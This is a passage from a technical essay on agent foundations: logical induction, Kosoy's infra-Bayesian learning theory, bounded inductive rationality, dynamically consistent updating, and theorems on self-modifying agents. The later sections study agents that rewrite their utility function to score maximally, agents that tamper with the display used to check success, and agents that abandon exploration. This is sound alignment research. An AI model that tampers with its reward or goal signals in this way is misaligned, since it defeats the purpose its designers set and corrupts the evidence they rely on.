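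This blocks the trick with 2 + 2 = 4, because the hypothesis already connects all the programs of that form. One observation yields all their outputs, so the refinement does not count. In the families that count a's, if Θ restricts k to between 2 and 10, the single observation that "aaa" outputs 1 settles that k is 3, so the claim that k is 3 is just another fact. If Θ does not relate the outputs for different strings, no finite number of outputs will yield the rule for all strings, so moving from Θ to the rule is a real discovery.

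Pure randomness does not count as rich under this condition either. The hypothesis that a sequence consists of fair coin tosses is a credal set with one member, so its only non-empty refinement is itself. The agent has this hypothesis before it observes anything, and even an endless sequence of tosses contains no further structure to find.

Kosoy thinks it very probable that the true computational universe satisfies the third condition, but she has not proved it. A proof would need exact definitions of the hypothesis class and of bounded randomness, and whether the condition holds could depend on both. Even a proof would establish only that Ξ exists, while a metacognitive agent has to find Ξ in a reasonable number of runs.

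## Logical induction as another way to handle uncertain mathematics

An agent that learns automata can learn quickly because it considers only one kind of pattern. MIRI researchers had earlier taken the opposite approach, seeking beliefs that would eventually reflect every mathematical pattern a polynomial-time program can find. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that nobody with limited computing power can exploit them. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this requirement, whereas Kosoy's metacognitive agents still lack an algorithm.

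### A market in mathematical statements

In the market, a share in statement A pays one dollar if A is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents represents a probability of 0.8. On day n the reasoner sets a price ℙₙ(A) for every statement A and must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a *deductive process* slowly releases proved statements. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

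A *trader* is a program that takes the day and all prices so far as input and outputs orders to buy and sell. It is *efficiently computable* if it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Many of the statements a trader holds may never be proved or refuted, so the criterion values its holdings in every *plausible world*. Such a world makes each statement true or false, agrees with everything proved so far, and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Like Kosoy's computational universes, a plausible world may be impossible in ways that the reasoner has not yet discovered. If Tᵢ is the trade made on day i and W(·) is the value of a holding in world W, the trader *exploits* the market when the set

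$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and stands to gain an unlimited one. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked less than 50 dollars by then. After 1,100 days it has spent 550 dollars on shares worth 1,100 dollars, and its profit keeps growing.

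A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost five dollars in total. Once "A or B" is proved, at least ten of the shares pay out in every plausible world, so together they are worth at least ten dollars, whichever statement is true.

The criterion weakens a standard from a classical argument for probability theory, which holds that a rational person never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the reasoner doesn't can offer such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude only unlimited gains by efficient traders. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the criterion, adds that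 defining efficiency as polynomial time is convenient but not essential.

### Patterns ahead of proof

A logical inductor can learn that all the statements in a family are true long before anyone could prove the later ones. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if a program can write down a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, … in polynomial time, then ℙₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

This applies to the route planner's slow program P1 and its fast equivalent P2. Let Aₙ be the statement that P1 and P2 give the same output on the n-th list of orders. If running P1 on that list takes 2ⁿ steps, a proof that consists of running it takes at least that long to write out. The inductor's price for Aₙ on day n still approaches $1. If it fell below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit and start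 again. The trader would never have more than a dollar at risk, and its profit would grow without limit.

When there is no pattern to find, prices converge to the right frequency. If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. For programs that never halt, the inductor's probability that they halt within any time limit a computer could calculate in advance approaches zero. But if the axioms cannot prove that such a program runs forever, the probability that it eventually halts stays above zero.

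The inductor also remains uncertain about some general claims. Some earlier writers wanted the probability of "every x has this property" to approach 1 as confirming examples accumulate. Logical inductors do not do this for every true generalisation, because no computable method can do so and also have beliefs that are consistent in the limit. If Peano arithmetic cannot prove that P1 and P2 agree on every list, the inductor will never become certain that they do. It will still become nearly certain about each list in turn, which is all the planner needs to route the vans.

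### How to build the market

The construction starts with the easier task of setting prices against a single trader whose strategy is known. Let V(A) be a proposed price for A, and T(V)[A] the number of shares in A that the trader would buy at prices V, counted as negative if it would sell. An adjustment rule raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell:

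$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(A)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(A)+T(V)[A])\big)$$

The trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem this rule leaves some set of prices V unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at one dollar, sells only at zero, or does nothing, so it cannot make money in any world. These prices may not be rational, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than one dollar.

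Next, the construction combines all efficient traders into one "trading firm". A budgeting routine first scales down each trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. The firm includes the k-th trader with every whole-number budget b, at weight 2^(−k−b). On day n it uses only the first n traders on its list. With these weights, the firm's members together can lose at most two dollars:

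$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$$

If any trader could exploit the market, its weighted share of the firm's profit would grow without limit, while the other traders in the firm could together lose at most two dollars. The firm would then exploit the market too. But the prices are set to counter the firm's orders and limit its total gain to one dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

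Every step is computable, but the search is enormous. With 30 statements and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁶⁰ sets of prices to consider, and checking each set involves about a billion ways of assigning true or false to the statements. The tolerance also halves every day. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but gives theorists an ideal of prediction to work from.

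### A sentence about its own price

A reasoner with beliefs about programs can be asked about its own. A standard technique from Gödel's work produces, for each day n, a sentence χₙ that refers to its own price:

$$\chi_n\ \text{is true exactly when}\ \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<\tfrac12$$

If the price is 30 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer makes 70 cents. If the price is 60 cents, it is false and a seller keeps the 60 cents. The earlier agent D, which does whatever a predictor rates as less likely, poses the same problem if the predictor is a logical inductor.

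The price must approach one half. Choose any small ε and suppose the price is below 1/2 − ε on infinitely many days. On each of those days χₙ is true, and running the pricing algorithm proves it. A trader can buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar, and then look for the next such day. It makes more than 50 cents each time with less than 50 cents at risk, so it exploits the market. If the price is above 1/2 + ε on infinitely many days, a trader who sells does equally well. A logical inductor allows neither, so its price leaves the band between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε on only finitely many days. This holds for every ε, and therefore

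$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)=\tfrac12$$

The full proof phases in the traders' orders gradually, because a trader may not switch abruptly from buying nothing to buying a share. Without that rule the market would fail, since no price could balance the orders of a trader who bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price.

With continuous traders, some price balances the orders, though it can change from day to day. Suppose one trader buys a share at 49 cents, sells a share at 51 cents, and changes its order evenly in between. It does nothing at exactly 50 cents, so the market can set that price. But then χₙ, which says the price is below 50 cents, is false every day. If a second trader responds by selling a fifth of a share a day, the orders balance at 49.8 cents, which makes χₙ true, and the second trader loses about 10 cents. Traders can bet on any pattern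 in whether the price is below 50 cents. The price therefore ends up too close to 50 cents for any efficient trader to profit by predicting the side. If χₙ used a threshold of 80 cents instead, the price would approach 80 cents.

Kosoy's fixed point for a paradoxical program was also 1/2, but it showed only that a hypothesis has a consistent meaning, while the market theorem describes what a particular reasoner comes to believe. Related theorems show that logical inductors learn to trust their own future beliefs, except in paradoxical cases.

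### Kosoy's four objections

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* allows that logical induction might have a role in metacognitive agents, but Kosoy's report lists four things it lacks.

Her first objection is that the guarantee concerns beliefs, while an agent needs to achieve its goals. With the payoffs used earlier, the planner should send the vans north without running P1 only if its probability of "north" is above 5/6. An error that moves the probability from 0.82 to 0.85 therefore changes its decision, while a larger one, from 0.88 to 0.98, does not. The criterion does not depend on whether an error changes a decision. It applies equally to statements about the vans and statements about digits of π, so the agent would need something else to learn which mistakes reduce its payoff.

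The second is that the guarantees hold only in the limit and have no useful rates. Anyone could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the result would still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no general rate is possible. Suppose a computable function f gave, for every provable statement A and every ε, a day after which the price of A always exceeded 1 − ε. Then a computer could decide whether any statement A is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a whole number b and a day n such that

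$$n>f(A,1/b)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_n(A)\le 1-1/b$$

If A is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A is not provable, the price of A converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. Together the searches would decide provability, which no algorithm can do for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, so f cannot exist.

This proof works for any computable method whose probabilities approach 1 on every provable statement and stay away from 1 on the rest, so a better-designed market wouldn't have a general rate either. A useful rate requires a narrower target. For a program with an n-state automaton, L\* makes at most n − 1 wrong predictions, but only because it isn't designed to cover all of arithmetic. The lack of a general rate is therefore a reason to restrict the hypotheses, as Kosoy does.

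She adds that the inductor learns from theorems in a fixed order, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient. To compare P1 with P2, the planner would run both on some well-chosen lists, whereas a deductive process that releases theorems by length of proof would first go through every theorem with a shorter proof, whatever its subject. A designer could supply a better order, but the inductor does not choose what it learns next.

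Kosoy's third objection is that logical induction disregards computing limits. The traders run in polynomial time, but the market that has to withstand them does not. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related point that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task needs and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, both of which someone assessing a system would want.

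Finally, the inductor doesn't use what it learns to improve how it learns. Suppose traders have made money by betting that one family of programs counts a's in threes, another in fives and a third in sevens. The construction will not give a larger starting weight to an untried trader that looks for elevens. This objection is less clear-cut than the others, since a trader can be any efficient program, including one that learns from past prices which patterns to look for next. The criterion guarantees that the market eventually reflects whatever such a trader could exploit. But without convergence rates, no theorem shows that the inductor learns the tenth family faster than the first.

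Demski replies that logical induction showed him what it means to do well at mathematical conjecture. This answers the third objection well, because a definition of success can be useful before anyone has a practical algorithm. Solomonoff induction is a precedent, since its basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. The reply answers the second objection less well, because a delivery firm that operates for ten years needs a guarantee that applies within ten years. It does not address the first or fourth objection, because a standard for belief does not determine which beliefs are worth the computing time or how to get better at forming them.

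### Keeping the market without the logic

Two of Kosoy's own papers from the same period approach the problem from the side of learning theory. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, considers questions that a reasoner could answer exactly only with more computing power than it has. To such a reasoner the answer is uncertain, so it should be possible to speak of the answer's expected value. The paper makes this precise for questions drawn from a known probability distribution. Let f(x) be the true answer to question x. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if every polynomial-time rival Q satisfies

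$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(n)$$

where n measures the size of the questions and ε(n) becomes negligible as they grow.

Suppose P1 outputs "north" on 80% of the planner's lists, and no efficient test gives any information about which ones. If f is 1 for "north" and 0 for "south", always estimating 0.8 gives an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. An estimate of 1 gives 0.20, and an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.25. If instead the output is "north" more often on Mondays, an estimator that ignores the day is not optimal, because one that uses it has a lower average error. Kosoy proved that optimal estimators exist in some cases and that they behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities.

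Unlike the market criterion, this definition holds the estimator to the same polynomial limit as competing estimators. But it requires specifying in advance how often each question comes up, a distribution that a logical inductor does not need.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) also uses a market, but applies it to observations instead of theorems. It starts with a countable list of hypotheses, each of which may leave part of the data unspecified. Each hypothesis has gamblers whose bets are certain to be profitable if it is true. The forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers cannot keep winning. Kosoy's main result is that the forecasts converge to agreement with any true hypothesis on the list.

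This avoids the Bayesian's mistake with the bit stream where the learner understands only the even positions. A gambler for the hypothesis "every even bit is 1" bets only on even bits, so it loses no money on the odd ones. If the forecast for the next even bit is 0.7, it pays 70 cents for a share that returns a dollar if the bit is 1. It keeps making money until the forecasts for even bits approach 1, and the forecaster can meanwhile learn about the odd bits separately.

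Kosoy has said that logical induction influenced her move away from complete Bayesian hypotheses, although she did not think logic was the important part. She was also unsure how much an agent needs a forecast, since it can apply the worst-case rule directly to its incomplete hypotheses. The regret bounds that she and Appel published in 2025 give the market a clearer use, since they apply to actions and have explicit rates. But they do not cover arithmetic or sentences about the agent's own beliefs, the cases logical induction handles best.

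### From prices to decisions

One might try to turn a logical inductor into an agent by having it choose the action with the best conditional forecast. Let B be the statement "the planner sends the vans south tonight" and A the statement "the vans earn 100 tonight". The inductor's conditional probability for A given B is ℙₙ(A and B)/ℙₙ(B), capped at 1 because early probabilities can be badly inconsistent. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "A and B" has probability 0.12 and B has probability 0.01, so without the cap the conditional probability would be 1,200%.

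They proved that conditional prices given B form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. But the planner is itself a program, so if it sends the vans north, B is provably false. Adding B to the axioms then produces a contradiction, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the prices given B. The planner therefore has no guarantee that its forecasts are reliable for the actions it won't take, which is where it most needs them to be.

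Trading does not correct this. To bet on A given B at a conditional price of 0.1, a trader buys one share in "A and B" and sells a tenth of a share in B. It gains 90 cents if both statements are true, loses 10 cents if only B is true, and breaks even if B is false. A trader can therefore bet heavily that going south would earn nothing, and lose nothing as long as the vans never go south. Its bets keep the conditional price low, so the planner keeps sending the vans north and never finds out, even if the south route would be better every evening.

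An agent can also do worse by learning a mathematical fact too early. Suppose someone trustworthy is about to work out a distant digit of π. If it is odd, they will ask the agent for 10 dollars. If it is even, they will pay the agent 100 dollars, but only if it would have paid had the digit been odd. Before anyone knows the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. An agent that has already worked out that the digit is odd sees only a loss of 10 dollars and refuses. Demski calls this problem counterlogical mugging and reported that asymptotic decision theory, an early proposal for treating each decision as one of a sequence, does badly on it.

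*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with the untested actions by making tests part of the definition of a rational agent. At each step t, the agent picks one of a finite set of options, makes an estimate αₜ of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory leaves the rewards of the other options undefined. It replaces traders with hypotheses, and each hypothesis h recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ for following the recommendation.

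A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. It must not overestimate its reward on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-r_t)\ \le\ 0$$

It also needs evidence against any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects to get. It must try the hypothesis's recommendations at some set of times M, and the hypothesis's record

$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

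must fall without limit at the times when the agent rejects it. If the record does not fall like this, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times.

Suppose the planner earns 0.90 an evening by running P1, on a scale where 100 counts as 1. A hypothesis recommends using P2 and promises 0.99. P2 actually earns 1, so each test adds 0.01 to the hypothesis's record. The planner can't keep rejecting this hypothesis and must raise its estimate to at least 0.99. Because the planner may not overestimate, it must then earn at least that much on average. Another hypothesis recommends always going south and promises 0.95. If south is the better route on half the evenings, following this hypothesis earns 0.70 on average, and its record falls by about 0.25 per test. The planner may keep rejecting this hypothesis as long as it keeps testing it. The tests can become rarer over time, so that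 the average reward lost to them per evening shrinks to zero.

The conditions also deal with an offer designed so that an agent cannot both know its own choice and always take the better option. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other is worth more. Under the new criterion, the hypothesis "take the sure 1/2" earns what it promises in every test, so the agent must come to expect at least 1/2. It can earn that on average only by taking the sure payment almost every time. A hypothesis that promises 1 from the other option earns 0 whenever the agent tests it.

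Oesterheld and colleagues proved that agents with limited computing power can satisfy the criterion. If one option always guarantees some reward, such an agent learns to earn at least that much. When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma this includes mutual cooperation, but the criterion does not ensure it.

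| Approach | What it guarantees | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | No efficient trader can exploit the beliefs | In the limit, with no computable rate that covers all theorems | Proved, with an impractical algorithm |
| Optimal estimators | Average error close to that of the best polynomial-time rival, on a known distribution of questions | The gap becomes negligible as questions grow | Existence proved in some cases |
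| Forecasting with incomplete models | Forecasts come to agree with every true hypothesis on a countable list | In the limit | Proved |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Average reward at least as high as reliable hypotheses promise | In the limit | Proved |
| Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds | Reward close to what the true models guarantee, when each round or episode starts afresh | Loss of order √T in the cases described earlier | Proved, though often without an efficient algorithm |
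| Metacognitive regret bound | Reward close to that of the best policy that can run programs | Loss grows more slowly than T | A goal, with no algorithm yet |

Bounded inductive rationality meets Kosoy's first objection because it judges agents by the rewards they earn, but it still gives a guarantee only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their criterion also counts only the reward from the present decision, not its effect on later ones, which makes the tests dangerous when there are traps. If a hypothesis keeps recommending the icy mountain pass and promises more reward there than any other route offers, the agent has to keep trying the pass. Once the agent has lost its vans, the criterion compares its rewards only with what hypotheses can deliver from the remaining options,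 so a bankrupt firm could still fully satisfy the criterion.

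## Checking whether the agent would change its own goals or decision rule

A theorem about an algorithm applies to an agent only while the agent runs that algorithm, and an agent that can rewrite itself may stop. A designer can test whether it would want to by having it plan in advance what to do after each possible observation, then comparing the plan with what it would choose once it had made the observation. An agent whose later choices always match its plan is *dynamically consistent*. An agent whose choices don't match would do better, by its present standards, if something forced it to follow the plan, so it should be willing to give up resources for that, or to rewrite the part of itself that would depart from the plan.

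### An agent that abandons its plan

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 90 dollars. If not, the agent must guess red or black, and wins 90 dollars if it is right. The agent's only hypothesis is a credal set covering every possible mix of black and yellow, and it judges its choices by their worst case.

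Let b be the number of black balls. If the agent plans to name black, it wins on the b black balls and the 60 − b yellow ones. That is 60 of the 90 balls, whatever b is, so the plan is worth 60 dollars. If it plans to name red, it wins on 30 + (60 − b) balls. In the worst case, b is 60 and the plan is worth 30 dollars. The agent therefore plans to name black.

Now suppose it learns that the ball is not yellow, and conditions each distribution in the set separately. The probability of red becomes 30/(30 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Red now guarantees 30 dollars and black guarantees nothing, so the agent names red. (If it could toss a coin that Murphy cannot foresee, it would do so and guarantee 45 dollars, still less than the plan was worth.)

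The agent can foresee before the draw that, without help, it will end up following the red plan. It should therefore pay up to 30 dollars for a machine that names black on its behalf, even though its goal never changes and it had taken the observation into account from the start.

The winnings on yellow cause the problem. In advance, a shortage of black balls did not hurt the black plan, because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. After conditioning, the agent no longer counts the yellow balls, so a shortage of black balls would badly hurt the plan. This could not happen with a single distribution. If the agent knew that there were 20 black balls, the yellow ones would add 40 dollars to either plan, and leaving the same amount out of both cannot change which is better. In a credal set, the amount varies between distributions, so leaving it out can change which distribution is the worst.

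The observation does not have to be evidence about anything. Kosoy developed infradistributions with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes an agent that sees a fair coin land and must then say "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

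The agent plans to say "tails" when the coin shows tails, because this raises its reward in the first world and doesn't lower it in the second. If it also says "tails" on heads, it earns 0.5 on average in the first world and 0.75 in the second, so it is guaranteed at least 0.5 on average in either world. Saying "heads" on heads would guarantee only 0.25. But once it sees heads, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so an agent that considers only what can still happen becomes indifferent between them. It does so even though seeing heads gives it no evidence about which world it is in, since the coin is fair in both.

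### Keeping the other winnings in the account

To fix this, the agent can store two things for each distribution: the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them to sum to 1, and the reward it would have earned on average from the outcomes that are now excluded. In the urn example, that reward is 60 − b dollars. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent values red at 30 + (60 − b) dollars, which is 30 in the worst case, and black at b + (60 − b) dollars, which is always 60, so it names black, as it had planned.

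An infradistribution H is a set of such pairs (m, c), where m assigns weights to outcomes and c is a constant, subject to some technical conditions. If f gives the reward for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m(f) is the weighted sum of these rewards, then the worst-case value of f is

$$\mathbb{E}_H(f)=\min_{(m,c)\in H}\big(m(f)+c\big)$$

Suppose the agent observes an event Z, and g gives the rewards it would have earned outside Z. Write f ⋆ g for the complete plan that earns f inside Z and g outside it. The updated value of f is

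$$\mathbb{E}_{H\mid Z,g}(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_H(f\star g)-\mathbb{E}_H(0\star g)}{\mathbb{E}_H(1\star g)-\mathbb{E}_H(0\star g)}$$

Only the first term in the numerator depends on f. The other terms shift and rescale every option's value equally, so the agent ranks its options after the observation as it ranked the complete plans before. This proves dynamic consistency for any infradistribution and any event for which the denominator is positive. When H contains just one probability distribution, g cancels and the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

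The denominator measures how much depends on the agent's conduct inside Z. If it is zero, then in the worst case nothing the agent does there matters, and the update is undefined. An agent with a prior over several infradistributions is less likely to have this problem, because the update multiplies the weight of each by its own denominator. A hypothesis on which the agent's choice no longer matters gets zero weight, and the agent relies on the others.

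A small change to the urn game shows why every update rule needs g. If the agent wins nothing on yellow, naming red is worth 30 dollars and naming black may be worth nothing, so a consistent agent names red. The agent is told "not yellow" in both games but should answer differently. The table compares update rules for an agent that must name a colour outright.

| If the ball is yellow | Plan made in advance | Condition every distribution | Keep only the likeliest distributions | Infradistribution update |
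|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wins | Black | Red | Black | Black |
| The agent wins nothing | Red | Red | Black | Red |

Economists met this problem first. Kovach (2021) observes that Bayes' rule is the natural way to update a single probability distribution, but that there is no equally obvious rule for updating a set of them. The fourth column uses the *maximum likelihood* rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991). It keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions them on the observation. In the urn, only b = 60 remains, so black is twice as likely as red in either game. Kosoy conditions on the true computational universe in the same way when she defines the omniscient law.

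Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) gives dynamically consistent rules that also apply Bayes' rule to a subset of the distributions, but their subset depends on the agent's preferences. For example, an agent that wins on yellow could keep the mixes with at least 30 black balls, and one that doesn't could keep those with at most 30. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* equates the infradistribution update with a rule by Gilboa and Schmeidler. They treat beliefs as an ordering of the agent's options, while Kosoy uses convex sets or, equivalently, a function that assigns each reward scheme its worst-case value.

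To stay consistent, the agent has to keep track of what it would have earned in situations that never arose. It needs only one number for each distribution, but to find that number it has to work out what it would have done on every branch it did not take.

The result is also narrower than reflective stability. It compares an agent with its later self when both have the same goal, hypotheses and worst-case rule, and both calculate without error. The agent at the urn has no reason to buy the machine that names black. The result doesn't establish whether the agent would accept a new goal, or a faster but cruder way of planning.

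### Copies and predictors

Even with dynamic consistency, the agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy would, by its causal standard, want to become a cooperator before anyone makes the copy. Diffractor describes the "Nirvana trick", which removes this reason to change. Each of the agent's hypotheses contains a fixed prediction of its policy. In one hypothesis the copy cooperates because the agent will, and in another the copy defects because the agent will. If the agent's actual move contradicts the prediction, the agent receives an enormous reward.

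Murphy picks the hypothesis that is worst for the agent, so he avoids any that the agent's move would contradict. If the agent cooperates, Murphy must pick the hypothesis in which the copy also cooperates, and the agent gets 3. If the agent defects, it gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates, and it no longer gains by replacing its decision rule.

Diffractor gives two versions of the reward for a contradicted prediction. An infinite reward handles every problem of this type but makes the mathematics less tidy. A finite reward, set to the maximum at every later step, fits learning theory better but covers fewer problems. It works only if a mispredicted agent would have a fair chance of proving the prediction wrong. Suppose a driver rescues a hiker from the desert only if he expects the hiker to pay him later. If he wrongly expects the hiker to refuse, the hiker dies in the desert and never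 gets the chance to pay. The finite version can then lead the agent to the wrong choice, so the agent could still want to replace a decision rule built on it.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, make rewriting an explicit choice. At each step t the agent picks an action in the world together with the policy πₜ₊₁, or the utility function uₜ₊₁, that it will use at the next step. (A utility function scores each history from 0 to 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor γ per step.) It can make any change at any time. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent by its original utility function and ask how it must value the future in order to do well. They recommend the value

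$$Q_t(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]$$

where h is the history so far and V is the value of what follows. The agent scores the future by its present utility function, which is why V keeps the subscript t, and predicts its later actions from the policy it is about to adopt. They call this agent *realistic*. An *ignorant* agent also uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on following its present policy, even if it is about to replace it. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have by then.

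If the route planner uses γ = 0.9, a score of 1 every evening forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The planner scores 0.9 an evening, for a total of 9, and discovers a command that would set its utility function to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic planner values this at 10 and gives the command. The ignorant planner calculates 9 either way, so it may give the command by accident. The realistic planner predicts that after the command it would have no reason to send the vans out. If the vans stay in the depot from tomorrow, giving the command is worth only tonight's 0.9 under its current utility function, so it declines.

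| Agent | Goals that score the future | Behaviour it expects of itself | Attitude to rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Its present policy, or the new one | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Present ones | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present ones | The new policy | Avoids harmful changes |

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each row. For the realistic agent, if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts acts as well as the initial one would have, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting that policy would lower its expected score now, and an optimal agent would not adopt it. The guarantee covers only histories the agent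 can reach, so the new policy may be terrible in situations that the agent's own actions rule out.

The argument goes back to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proved a version for an agent that changes itself only when the change brings a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition. Their agent may break ties in any way, so it may make harmless changes, such as adopting faster code that behaves identically. Hibbard's result shows that a safe optimal policy exists, while theirs shows that all optimal policies are safe in this sense.

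Their theorem is consistent with the case of the copy, in which a sound causal reasoner does rewrite itself, because the theorem rests on an assumption that the case violates. They call it *modification-independence*, meaning that what the agent observes may depend on its actions in the world, but never directly on how it has changed itself. The assumption fails if the agent has a copy or if anyone can read its code.

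An agent that keeps its goal may still tamper with the evidence about whether it has met that goal. In the paper's main example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function. A realistic version would leave the function alone because changing it would lead to fewer wins, but the theorem does not rule out tampering with the board display the program uses to check whether it has won.

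They also warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself into one that no longer explores, because exploration usually lowers the reward it expects. Their warning covers Thompson sampling, another name for the posterior sampling that Kosoy uses to prove regret bounds. An agent that started with posterior sampling but judged rewrites by expected reward could therefore replace it. The new version would be better on average over the agent's prior, but it might have no regret bound in the environment the agent is actually in. A designer who wants the regret bound to last has to make the agent judge rewrites by that bound.

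### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it only comes close. They call an agent an *ε-optimiser* in a given situation if its chosen action is worth at most ε less than the best one, counting all discounted future reward. The agent starts as an ε-optimiser and may then rewrite itself. They proved that by step t, its expected future reward can fall short of what its original policy would then offer by at most

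$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is that, at the start, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ, and the agent tolerates any discounted loss up to ε. The later the loss occurs, the larger it can be and still stay within ε after discounting.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the planner's initial error is 1% of the maximum of 10. The possible loss grows to 0.29 by evening 11, just over 1 by evening 23, and the full 10 by evening 45. Tětek and colleagues show that the loss can come close to this, using a chain of policies in which each hands over to the next. For the planner, the first 44 policies would earn 1 an evening and all the later ones nothing. Discounted to the first evening, the lost income is worth 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, so adopting the chain is within the permitted error.

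If the agent cares less about later evenings, this matters little, since the whole loss was worth less than 0.1 to it at the start. But designers often discount because planning far ahead is too hard, and they still want the agent to do well in the long run. A discount factor closer to 1 slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error of 1% of the maximum, the agent could lose everything after about 460 steps.

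The bound also holds only on average over what the agent may observe. If an observation on the first evening has a probability of 1%, the planner could adopt a successor that earns nothing once it occurs. The expected loss is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, again within the permitted error, but the firm is ruined if the observation occurs. Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem for the perfect realistic agent, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues claim only that the theorem holds with probability 1, while Everitt and colleagues claimed it for every sequence of observations. The two claims differ only if some observations have probability zero, which both papers exclude.

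Errors of knowledge turn out to be less dangerous than errors of choice. Tětek and colleagues consider a perfect optimiser whose utility function, beliefs or discount factor is slightly wrong. Such an agent picks the rewrites that are best by its own lights, and by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues these do not make it any worse by its own lights later. Its loss does not grow with time:

| What is wrong | Greatest loss, by the correct standard | Example with γ = 0.9 |
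|---|---|---|
| Scores are off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 for ε = 0.01 |
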